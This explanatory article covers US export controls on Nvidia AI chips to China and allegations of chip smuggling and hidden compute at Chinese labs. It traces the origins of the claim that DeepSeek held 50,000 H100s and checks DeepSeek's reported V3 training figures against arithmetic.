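# Claims about smuggled AI chips and Chinese labs' hidden computing power, and how to judge them

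## The chips, the export rules and what is in dispute

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the processors used to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of these AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. The restrictions are meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Chinese labs, most famously DeepSeek of Hangzhou, have still kept releasing strong models. Since 2024 journalists, US officials, analysts and rival companies have offered two explanations. One is that traders smuggle restricted chips into China in large numbers. The other is that Chinese labs own or use undisclosed computing power, often called hidden compute. Nvidia, the labs and the Chinese government have disputed many of these claims.

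Much of the confusion comes from the export rules. Nvidia could sell some chips to Chinese companies without a licence in September 2023 but needed one by the end of that year. Chinese companies could usually rent chips in Malaysia that they were not allowed to buy there. An allegation is therefore hard to judge without knowing which chip it concerns, where the chip was, and when.

### The chips

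The rules are based mainly on two measures, the number of calculations a chip performs each second and the bandwidth of its connection to neighbouring chips. Bandwidth matters because labs train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave fast chips idle.

| Chip | Speed (trillion 8-bit operations per second) | Connection bandwidth (GB per second) | When sellers could export it to China without a licence |
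|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 600 | 2020 to October 2022 |
| H100 | 1,979 (1,513 as a plug-in card) | 900 (600 as a plug-in card) | In effect never: the first rule came in its launch year, 2022 |
| H800 | 1,513 (plug-in card) | 400 | March 2023 to October 2023 |
| H20 | 296 | 900 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 900 | Never; licences possible since January 2026 |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | about 5,000 | 1,800 | Never |

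The H100, H800, H20 and H200 belong to the generation Nvidia calls Hopper, and Blackwell is the next generation. The figures for the A100, H800 and H20 come from Chiao's compilation of data sheets, *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, and those for the H100 and H200 come from Nvidia. The Blackwell speed is the one used for comparisons in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the think tank Institute for Progress.

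Some of these numbers are doubled on Nvidia's pages. Nvidia lists the H200 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which assumes the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zeros. Without that assumption, the speed is 1,979 trillion. It is easy to mix the two kinds of figure by mistake, which makes an H100 look thirteen times as fast as an H20, when the ratio is a little under seven.

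### How the rules changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first general controls on AI chips in October 2022. According to Chiao's summary, they set limits of 600 GB per second on a chip's connection speed and 4,800 on its processing score. The score, which later rules call total processing performance, is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its connection speed is 600 GB per second, so it reached both limits.

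Chiao writes that an exportable chip had to stay below both limits, but Nvidia's next product suggests that staying below one was enough. In late 2022 Nvidia released the A800 for Chinese customers. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023), the only difference from the A100 was that its connection speed was cut from 600 to 400 GB per second. Its score was still 4,992. The H800, a similar adaptation of the H100, followed in March 2023.

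In October 2023 BIS closed that route by limiting both the processing score and performance density, which is roughly the score per unit of chip area. A slower connection no longer helped, and the A800 and H800 became restricted. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has the H100's fast connection but a small fraction of its computing speed. The H20's score is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below one of the new limits, 2,400. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote at the time that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line".

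In *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, the research group Epoch AI puts Chinese imports of the H20 at almost $18 billion before April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require a licence for it too. Three months later, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, the Trump administration reversed course and said it would approve licences. The licence requirement stayed, although people often call this the end of the H20 ban. Khan and colleagues wrote that December that Washington had approved only limited quantities. Beijing had meanwhile restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume as expected.

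On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The rule that carried this out, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. Exporters still need a license, but officials now decide applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. The change covers chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. An H200 scores about 15,800 and has a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second. The change does not cover Blackwell chips such as the B300, which scores 60,000 according to MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's briefing.

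The conditions attached to an H200 licence create records that could help anyone tracing chips later. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test samples from the shipments. Exports to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of units shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer has to screen its own customers, and the applicant has to list remote users from China and several other countries.

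Deliveries were still slow. The first H200s under the new policy reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November Nvidia had stopped shipping. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) gives sales of $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October, ten approved Chinese buyers, and about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter. The sales and stock figures are hard to reconcile. At about $25,000 per H100, the price implied by cases in Epoch AI's study, $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia booked most of the Hong Kong stock in other quarters or had not yet booked it, or one of the numbers is wrong.

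The latest change concerns remote access, in which a customer in China uses chips in a data centre outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on publication four days later. Under the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12,000,000. At the scores given above, that is about 760 H100s or 200 B300s, a small cluster for a leading lab. Linked data centres count together towards the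 threshold.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what a shopper or social media user sees next. It also adds a licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted from their declared buyer or destination. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced.

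### What was unlawful, and for whom

US export law applies to anyone who exports the chips, re-exports them from a third country, or transfers them within a country to a buyer who needs a licence. Whether a shipment is legal often depends on what those people know. Before November 2026, a trader in California could ship H100s without a licence to a Malaysian company that really meant to use them in Malaysia. If the trader knew that the chips would go on to Shenzhen, the same shipment was a crime. This is why smuggling cases focus so much on false buyers and false paperwork, and why a missing chip in Malaysia is weaker evidence than it may seem, because somebody still has to show where it went.

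Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so a dealer in Shenzhen can advertise H100s openly and a lab can buy them without breaking Chinese law. US rules do cover transfers inside China, but American prosecutors can rarely reach the people involved. Because the market is open and dealers want customers, they are willing to talk, and reporters can count how many there are.

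Renting computing power was lawful for longer than many news stories implied. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In April 2026 Epoch AI described renting as generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists. The rules on buying chips were stricter. A company headquartered in China needed a licence for restricted chips to be exported to its own data centre in Singapore, though it could rent time on identical chips in a neighbouring building.

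The new rule may raise fresh questions about whether some of those old deals were legal. BIS included assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres serving Chinese customers, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. For now, a report that a Chinese lab used Blackwell chips in Malaysia in 2025 does not by itself mean that anyone committed a crime.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

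Headlines and speeches tend to run together five statements, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The lab owns the chips. Purchase records or an inventory would settle this.
2. The chips are restricted. This depends only on the type of chip and the date of export.
3. Someone smuggled the chips into China. This requires evidence of the route and of the missing licence.
4. The lab used chips remotely. Contracts or usage logs from a data centre abroad would show it.
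5. The lab trained a particular model on the chips. That takes the lab's own records, or traces in the model itself.

Heron is an invented lab in Shanghai. In June 2023 it bought 5,000 H800s, which were not restricted at the time. In September 2026 it received 1,000 H200s, which are restricted but came under a US licence, so they were not smuggled. It also bought 300 smuggled B200s from a dealer whose courier had brought them from Malaysia on false papers. Heron keeps these in its own building, so it does not use them remotely. During 2025 it rented 2,000 B200s in a Malaysian data centre and used them remotely, but only to answer customers' questions. It trained its best-known model entirely on the H800s.

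A story could correctly say that Heron "has smuggled Nvidia chips", but it would be wrong to say that Heron built its famous model with smuggled chips. Heron could truthfully deny the second claim without addressing the first. A writer in 2026 could also truthfully describe Heron's H800s as a type of chip that now needs a licence, but most readers would wrongly take this to mean that Heron had broken the rules to get them.

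### Counting in H100-equivalents

Smuggled shipments mix old and new chips, so a plain count can mislead. Analysts convert to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing speed. Epoch AI bases its version on 8-bit operations per second, without the doubling for zeros, which are the figures in the table above. The conversion is

number of chips × (speed of the chip ÷ 1,979).

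One US case in Epoch AI's study involved 400 A100s, equivalent to 400 × 624 ÷ 1,979, or 126 H100s. A thousand H20s are equivalent to about 150 H100s, and a thousand B200s to about 2,500, so the computing power of "a thousand Nvidia chips" can vary by a factor of about seventeen depending on the model. Epoch AI equates the $18 billion of H20s that China imported legally with about 220,000 H100s, which converts back to roughly 1.5 million actual chips.

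H100-equivalents measure only processing speed. Training usually depends on that speed, but running a finished model usually depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. The H20 reads memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100's 3.35, so a lab with many H20s can serve more users than its total in H100-equivalents suggests. The unit can also undercount Blackwell chips, because they can calculate with 4-bit numbers and Hopper chips cannot. Khan and colleagues estimate that a B300 is three times as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, but by late 2025 they had found no sign that leading companies used 4-bit for large-scale training.

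### The main disputes, 2024 to December 2026

Epoch AI gathered many of the press reports and court cases up to April 2026. *Nvidia Tries to Get Ahead of Jensen Huang's Week From Hell* (Yildirim, 2026) covers the events around Nvidia at the end of that November.

- July 2024: The *Wall Street Journal* reports more than 70 distributors selling restricted chips online in China.
- August 2024: The *New York Times* finds nearly 100 shops claiming to sell them, and one vendor describes an order of 2,000 chips.
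- January 2025: A claim spreads that DeepSeek has 50,000 H100s, while the lab's own account mentions only H800s.
- July 2025: The *Financial Times* reports that smugglers moved over $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China from April to July.
- Late 2025: Bloomberg reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported far more chips than Nvidia's inspectors counted at its sites.
- December 2025: The Information reports, from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek is using smuggled Blackwell chips, and Nvidia says it has seen no evidence.
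- Early 2026: US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company supplying China.
- April 2026: Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.
- During 2026: Analysts search DeepSeek's published models for numerical traces of the chips that created them.
- November 2026: The Information alleges that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to a businesswoman linked to Megaspeed helped at least $7.5 billion of chips reach China.
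- November 2026: BIS and lawyers for the industry differ over whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were lawful.
- December 2026: Committees of both houses of Congress schedule Huang for questioning, with a public Senate hearing on AI export controls set for 3 December.

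## Tracing a number to its source: the claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s

One of the most repeated claims about hidden compute in China is that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. It spread in the last week of January 2025, just after the lab released its reasoning model R1, and it was a simple explanation for how a little-known Chinese company had come close to the best American models. Nvidia has never been able to sell H100s to China without a licence, so a stock of that size would mean that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion of chips to a single lab. The number seems to come from a different claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

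### From "Hopper" to "H100"

The earliest known version is a November 2024 post in which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter on the technology business, quoted it on 27 January 2025. Hopper chips include the H800 and H20 as well as the H100, so a lab could own 50,000 of them without any having been smuggled.

The H100 version comes from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta. Wang spoke to CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2025, according to *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025), Newsio's repost of CNBC's article. In GoTranscript's transcript, Wang said that Chinese labs "have more H100s than people think", and the interviewer added that they were not supposed to have these chips. Wang agreed and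 said, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s". He said the lab could not talk about them because of the export controls.

Wang gave no source. His explanation for DeepSeek's silence also makes the claim hard to test, because a lab might say nothing, or deny having smuggled chips, whether or not it had them. In *DeepSeek*, his April 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies points out that if DeepSeek admitted using H100s, it would be confessing to a breach of US law. This incentive to hide the chips is a reason to give DeepSeek's own statements little weight, but it isn't evidence that the chips exist.

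Thompson guessed that Wang was referring to Patel's post. Nobody has confirmed this, though the numbers match and the post was two months old by then. The mistake is easy to make. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had also said in interviews that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. He corrected this in a footnote to his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (29 January 2025), calling it "a subtly incorrect summary of the reporting". He had assumed that the reports meant the H100, which is by far the best-known Hopper chip.

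Wang may have had his own information. If so, his figure contradicts Patel's, because a stock of 50,000 H100s is very different from a stock of 50,000 Hopper chips of several types. The matching number would then be a coincidence.

On 27 January Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025), published in *Fortune*, reported the exchange along with the doubts of two investors. Ted Mortonson of the investment bank Baird did not believe that DeepSeek could have built its model with H800s. Gavin Baker of Atreides Management thought that only a lab that also had much larger clusters could do a cheap training run. Both men were reasoning from the quality of the model and offered no information about DeepSeek's chips.

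News outlets stated the claim more strongly as it spread, even when describing the same interview. Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* reported that Wang "suspected" the lab had the chips, and described most of the suspicion around DeepSeek as speculation. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that Wang had "confirmed" that DeepSeek was using banned H100s.

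### What SemiAnalysis estimated

SemiAnalysis published its own account, *DeepSeek Debates*, on 31 January. In it, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, "not the same as 50,000 H100, as some have claimed". They estimated that about 10,000 were H800s, 10,000 were H100s and 30,000 were H20s. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, before export controls applied to them. The fund and the lab shared all these chips, kept them in more than one place, and used them for trading and research as well as for training and running models.

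Patel and colleagues wrote in the article that DeepSeek had "access to" the chips, which could include rented chips. They also wrote that the lab had "orders for many more H20's", so some of the 30,000 H20s may still have been on order in January 2025.

The article mostly offers the firm's belief as evidence. For details it refers readers to SemiAnalysis's Accelerator Model, a paid data product. Outsiders cannot check the workings without buying it, and no buyer has published a check. Allen told Congress that the estimate cited anonymous industry sources. This is normal for such research, since suppliers and data centre staff talk to analysts anonymously, and SemiAnalysis specialises in tracing who buys which chips. But nobody else can judge how many sources there were or how close they were to DeepSeek's data centres.

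One piece of public evidence supports the claim. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of GPUs without limits on use. This is consistent with a large fleet, but recruiters have reasons to exaggerate, and the advertisements don't show how many of the GPUs were H100s.

Patel described the estimate again at about the same time, in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*). He said DeepSeek had publicly stated only two numbers, the 10,000 chips of 2021 and about 2,000 H800s for the main training run of its V3 model, but SemiAnalysis believed the real total was "closer to 50,000 GPUs". This time he did not say "Hopper". If he meant all of DeepSeek's chips, including A100s, only about 40,000 would be Hopper chips. He was speaking loosely and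 probably did not intend a new estimate, but the difference of 10,000 chips is as large as the whole H100 estimate.

Every figure in the estimate is a multiple of 10,000. This suggests that SemiAnalysis had a rough size for each stock, not an exact count, so "about 10,000 H100s" could easily be off by several thousand.

DeepSeek could have had 50,000 chips and still used only 2,048 for the training run it described, because a lab also needs chips for experiments and for serving users. As Patel said on the podcast, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s in a year when it disclosed having bought more than 400,000 GPUs. Some readers took the 50,000 estimate as a refutation of DeepSeek's published training figures. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*, for example, contrasted the two numbers.

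### Could High-Flyer have paid for it?

Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Newspapers often quoted the $1.6 billion as if it were a separate finding, but it was almost certainly calculated from the chip count and a price per server. If so, it cannot confirm the chip count.

It can still be checked for consistency. The Chinese import figures in Epoch AI's study imply a price of about $12,000 per H20, so 30,000 of them would cost $360 million. At about $25,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $250 million, and 10,000 H800s might cost about the same. The Hopper chips alone would then cost roughly $860 million. Amodei guessed that 50,000 of them would cost on the order of $1 billion. The rest of each server and the older A100s could plausibly bring the total to $1.6 billion.

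The headline numbers alone don't show which chips the money is supposed to have bought. The figure of 50,000 leaves out the A100s, and all four types together total 60,000. Allen gives the spending more exactly as $1.63 billion, which is about $27,000 per chip for 60,000 chips or nearly $33,000 per chip for 50,000. Both are believable prices for one chip's share of a server. Elsewhere in their article, Patel and colleagues were confident only that hardware spending was well above $500 million, a much weaker claim than $1.6 billion.

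A stronger reason for doubt is that High-Flyer may not have had the money. According to Patel and colleagues, the fund paid for DeepSeek itself because outside investors had shown little interest. A congressional report of April 2025 puts High-Flyer's initial funding at $420 million, about a quarter of the supposed spending on servers and a sixth of the total including operating costs. (The report's footnote cites a Chinese newspaper article about 3 billion yuan of the fund's own money. The English translation of the article's title names a different fund, Ubiquant, but the Chinese title names High-Flyer.) A hedge fund mostly manages other people's money and can buy chips only with its own capital and profits. Patel called High-Flyer very profitable but cited no accounts.

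This does not rule out the estimate. The $420 million was only the initial funding, High-Flyer bought its A100s before DeepSeek existed, and it may not yet have paid for the H20s on order. The doubt also applies mostly to the total number of chips. The initial funding alone could have covered 10,000 H100s, which would have cost around $250 million. Wang's 50,000 would have cost $1.25 billion, not including servers.

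### Amodei's reading of the mix

Amodei's essay was the most careful early attempt to work out what the estimate implied about smuggling. It appeared two days before SemiAnalysis's long article but already cited the firm for the mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, so SemiAnalysis had evidently circulated the estimate earlier. Amodei warned that "we can't be certain" the report was true. He reasoned that DeepSeek must have got any H100s through smuggling, that the H800s had probably shipped before they were banned, and that the H20s were still legal, although he thought they should not be.

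Amodei concluded that the export controls were working, since otherwise DeepSeek would probably have had a full fleet of H100s. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter controls, which gave him a motive to play up the smuggling. But his reading implied a much smaller smuggled share than Wang's did.

Having "access to" H100s is not enough to show smuggling, because it could include renting chips in another country, which was generally lawful at the time. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres, so renting probably does not explain all 10,000, though it could explain some.

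The essay also shows how a plain count of chips can mislead. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek was within a factor of two or three of the major American labs, and gave xAI's Colossus cluster as an example. Colossus had 100,000 H100s, according to Sherwood News, which is twice 50,000. But most of DeepSeek's chips on this estimate were H20s, which are slow. If the H800 computes as fast as the H100, as SemiAnalysis has it, the fleet in H100-equivalents is

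10,000 H100s + 10,000 H800s + 30,000 × (296 ÷ 1,979) ≈ 24,500.

By this measure Colossus was about four times as large, and Wang's version of the claim doubles DeepSeek's real computing power.

### How 50,000 became 60,000

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a bipartisan panel, published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee wrote that DeepSeek had "at least 60,000 Nvidia chips". Although the committee has the power to demand documents, it took this estimate from SemiAnalysis. Its footnotes for both the total and the breakdown (10,000 A100s, 30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s) cite *DeepSeek Debates*. The total is higher than 50,000 because it includes the 10,000 A100s from 2021.

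The committee had its own evidence on other subjects. It cites Chinese corporate filings for DeepSeek's ownership and an OpenAI document for the accusation that DeepSeek had copied the outputs of American models, but it cites no such document for the number of chips. Even its statement that Nvidia had made over a million chips for the Chinese market comes from the same SemiAnalysis article. Patel and colleagues wrote "in the last 9 months" at the end of January 2025, and the committee changed this to "since March 2024", which is about two months too early.

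The committee also wrote in the report's summary that DeepSeek "reportedly utilizes tens of thousands of chips that are currently restricted" from export to China, which is correct but easy to misread. The committee's own list includes 30,000 such chips, made up of A100s, H800s and H100s. But High-Flyer bought the A100s before the rules existed, and DeepSeek could have bought the H800s lawfully in 2023. Only the 10,000 H100s were of a type that exporters could never freely sell to China. By the time the report came out, the government had also begun to require a licence for the H20, so a critic could truthfully have called all 60,000 chips "currently restricted".

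Later statements dropped the caution. A press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), changed "at least" to "over 60,000 Nvidia chips" and put the number under the heading "Illicit Chip Procurement". In Claims Journal (2025), an insurance trade publication, lawmakers said that DeepSeek "has" at least 60,000 processors, though the article mentioned SemiAnalysis. Nine days after the report, the committee's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), announced that the report had revealed that chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek, omitting the word "reportedly".

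In 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to the Commerce Department about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek. The committee's *Nvidia products used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army* quotes the letter as presenting DeepSeek's use of restricted chips as something the committee had "detailed in its April 2025 report". That reference leads to the committee's footnotes, then to SemiAnalysis's article, and then to unnamed sources. By then the committee had also obtained records from Nvidia, which the letter used to describe how Nvidia helped DeepSeek improve R1. This was new evidence, but giving a customer technical help does not show how the customer got its chips.

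Nvidia answered the April report without discussing the numbers. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) quotes Nvidia as saying that it follows "to the letter" the government's directions on what it can sell. DeepSeek did not respond.

### The Reuters article of June 2025

On 23 June 2025 Reuters reported new claims from an unnamed senior State Department official. The Indian broadcaster NDTV republished the full article as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official said that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, had "sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls", and was trying to reach US chips remotely through data centres in the region. The official declined to say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the controls, and gave no further details about the shell companies.

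NDTV's headline overstated the official's claim by changing "sought to" evade to "evaded". The part about remote access did not describe an offence, because renting such chips abroad was still generally lawful and DeepSeek was not on a US blacklist.

Three other sources "familiar with the matter" told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s obtained after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 Wang had claimed. Reuters could not verify the number. Nvidia contradicted all four sources: "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100." DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about its chips, and neither did two Chinese ministries.

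The official, the three sources and SemiAnalysis could all be right, because 10,000 H100s is a large volume but far fewer than 50,000. However, neither the official nor the sources gave a number, so they do not confirm SemiAnalysis's estimate, and a stock of 3,000 would fit what the three sources said just as well. The article does give some support to the claim that DeepSeek had any H100s at all.

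Nvidia's denial is the hardest piece of evidence to fit with the rest. The company did not explain what its review had covered. It has records of its sales, but smugglers buy through front companies to keep the real destination out of them. The statement also concerns the chips that DeepSeek "used", so if Nvidia meant the training of the published models, it could be accurate even if DeepSeek owned H100s and used them for other work. Thompson had also argued in January that DeepSeek used H800s, because its engineers had gone to great trouble to work around slow connections between chips, a problem they would not have had with H100s. Allen called this strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s as it said, but he noted that it does not show what else was in its data centres.

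### How much of it was unlawful

For each version of the claim, a reader can easily calculate the share of chips that always needed a licence for export to China.

| Version | Chips | H100s among them | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, January 2025 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100% |
| SemiAnalysis, January 2025 | 50,000 Hopper | about 10,000 | 20% |
| House committee, April 2025 | 60,000, with A100s | 10,000 | 17% |
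| Reuters' three sources, June 2025 | no total given | some, far fewer than 50,000 | unknown, above zero |
| Nvidia, June 2025 | no total given | none used | 0% |

The change from "Hopper" to "H100" therefore multiplied the alleged smuggling by five. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), takes a view close to SemiAnalysis's. It describes the "vast majority" of the chips behind R1 and V3 as H800s and H20s that Nvidia had sold freely.

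The H100s would have mattered more than their 20% share of the chips suggests. They are much faster than H20s, so in SemiAnalysis's version they supply 10,000 of the roughly 24,500 H100-equivalents, or 41% of the computing power. The H20s make up 60% of the chips but supply only 18% of the computing power.

The share also depends on when the H800s arrived and where the H100s were, and nobody has published either fact. Patel said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that DeepSeek had bought its cluster of about 2,000 H800s in late 2023, close to the October cut-off. If all 10,000 H800s had been exported after the cut-off, the unlawful share of the Hopper chips would rise to 40%. If DeepSeek rented all of the H100s abroad, the share would fall to zero. Even if SemiAnalysis's estimate is exactly right, the number of smuggled chips could be anywhere from zero to 20,000, though a number near 10,000 fits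 its account best.

### Does the number have more than one origin?

By the summer of 2025, the claim that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of restricted chips had appeared in a television interview, several newspapers, an essay by the head of an American lab, testimony to Congress and a congressional report. Each additional report strengthens the evidence for a claim only if it is independent of the others. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and one credible report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Three independent reports then raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If two of the reports merely repeat the third, the odds rise only to 4 to 1.

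A reader can find out by tracing each report back to someone who could have seen the chips, the invoices or the shipments. Most of this tracing relies on footnotes and dates. Where they are missing, the details of a number can reveal its origin. Two investigators working separately might both conclude that DeepSeek had about 60,000 chips, but they would be very unlikely to both divide them into 10,000, 30,000, 10,000 and 10,000. Reprinting a wire story adds no support for its claims, as when the Taipei Times (2025) printed the Reuters article the day after it appeared.

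Comparing only the totals would have misled a reader. The committee's figure of 60,000 has the same origin as SemiAnalysis's 50,000, even though the totals differ. Wang also gave a figure of 50,000, but his refers to something else.

SemiAnalysis is the only known origin of the claims about the fleet's size and mix, and we don't know how many sources it had. The claim that DeepSeek had some H100s is better supported. The State Department official and Reuters' three sources also back it, and Allen mentions Chinese press reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s. Since most of these people are anonymous, some of them may have been repeating each other, or repeating SemiAnalysis, whose estimate had been public for months. DeepSeek more likely than not had H100s, and probably thousands of them, but the only support for the figure of 50,000 is what Wang called his "understanding".

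## Checking a lab's own account: DeepSeek's reported training runs

DeepSeek has published how much computing power it used to train its best-known models, but never how many chips it has. The training figures are easier to test than SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips, because the models are free to download and anyone can compare the reported training time with the size of the model and the speed of the chips.

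### What DeepSeek reported for V3

DeepSeek released V3, the general-purpose model on which it later built R1, on 26 December 2024. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the lab wrote that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and post-training, which makes it follow instructions, took 5,000.

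DeepSeek arrived at a cost of $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The lab described the chips as "our own cluster", so it paid no such rental bill. Buying 2,048 of them at about $25,000 each would have cost around $50 million, excluding servers and networking.

The sum also covers only the official training run. DeepSeek wrote that it excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design and train the model again to see how much that part matters.

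### The arithmetic

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A token is a word or part of a word, and a parameter is one of the numbers that training adjusts. The model uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition when it makes a prediction, and the training software needs about twice as many operations to work out the correction. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The total is

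6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

The reported 2.788 million GPU-hours are about 10 billion seconds of chip time, so each chip must have averaged

3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 10^10 = 330 trillion operations per second.

The H800 comes as a plug-in card and as a faster module for large servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the lab's engineers, says DeepSeek used the module. The module computes as fast as an H100, with a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The run therefore averaged 33% of the 16-bit peak or 17% of the 8-bit peak. V3's training mixed 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, so the fairest percentage is between the two.

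Both percentages are believable. Chips in a large training run never reach their peak, because they spend time waiting for each other. Zhao and colleagues measured this idle time at about 2 seconds of every 20-second training step. Up to 20 of each chip's processing units were also busy moving data instead of calculating.

DeepSeek's figures can be compared with those for Meta's Llama 3 405B, which took 30.8 million GPU-hours to train according to *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, by Nathan Lambert of the research institute Ai2, published on Interconnects. Zhao and colleagues calculate that Llama needed 2,448 billion operations per token and V3 needed 250 billion. (The rule of thumb gives 222 billion for V3 because it leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones.) Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, so each of its chips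 averaged around 330 trillion operations per second. The same method gives 386 trillion for V3's pretraining. DeepSeek's figures therefore imply about 17% more work per chip than Meta's, a difference that 8-bit arithmetic could easily explain.

DeepSeek's figures also fit each other closely. While comparing two network designs, Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens per day. At that speed, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 2.667 million GPU-hours, within about 0.1% of the reported 2.664 million. The match is less impressive than it looks, because DeepSeek probably calculated its total from a rounded rate instead of reading it from a log. It reported using 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly 2,664,000. The total may also leave out time lost to crashes, although DeepSeek wrote that it never had to return the run to an earlier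 state.

The check could have caught a large lie about training time alone. If DeepSeek had reported 300,000 GPU-hours, its chips would have needed to run at about 3,000 trillion operations per second, far above their peak. But the check would miss a lab that understated both the training time and the amount of text, because outsiders can count V3's parameters in the published files but not the tokens used in training. If DeepSeek had actually used 30 trillion tokens and 5.6 million GPU-hours, and halved both numbers in its report, the implied speed would be the same. Nobody has produced evidence that DeepSeek did this.

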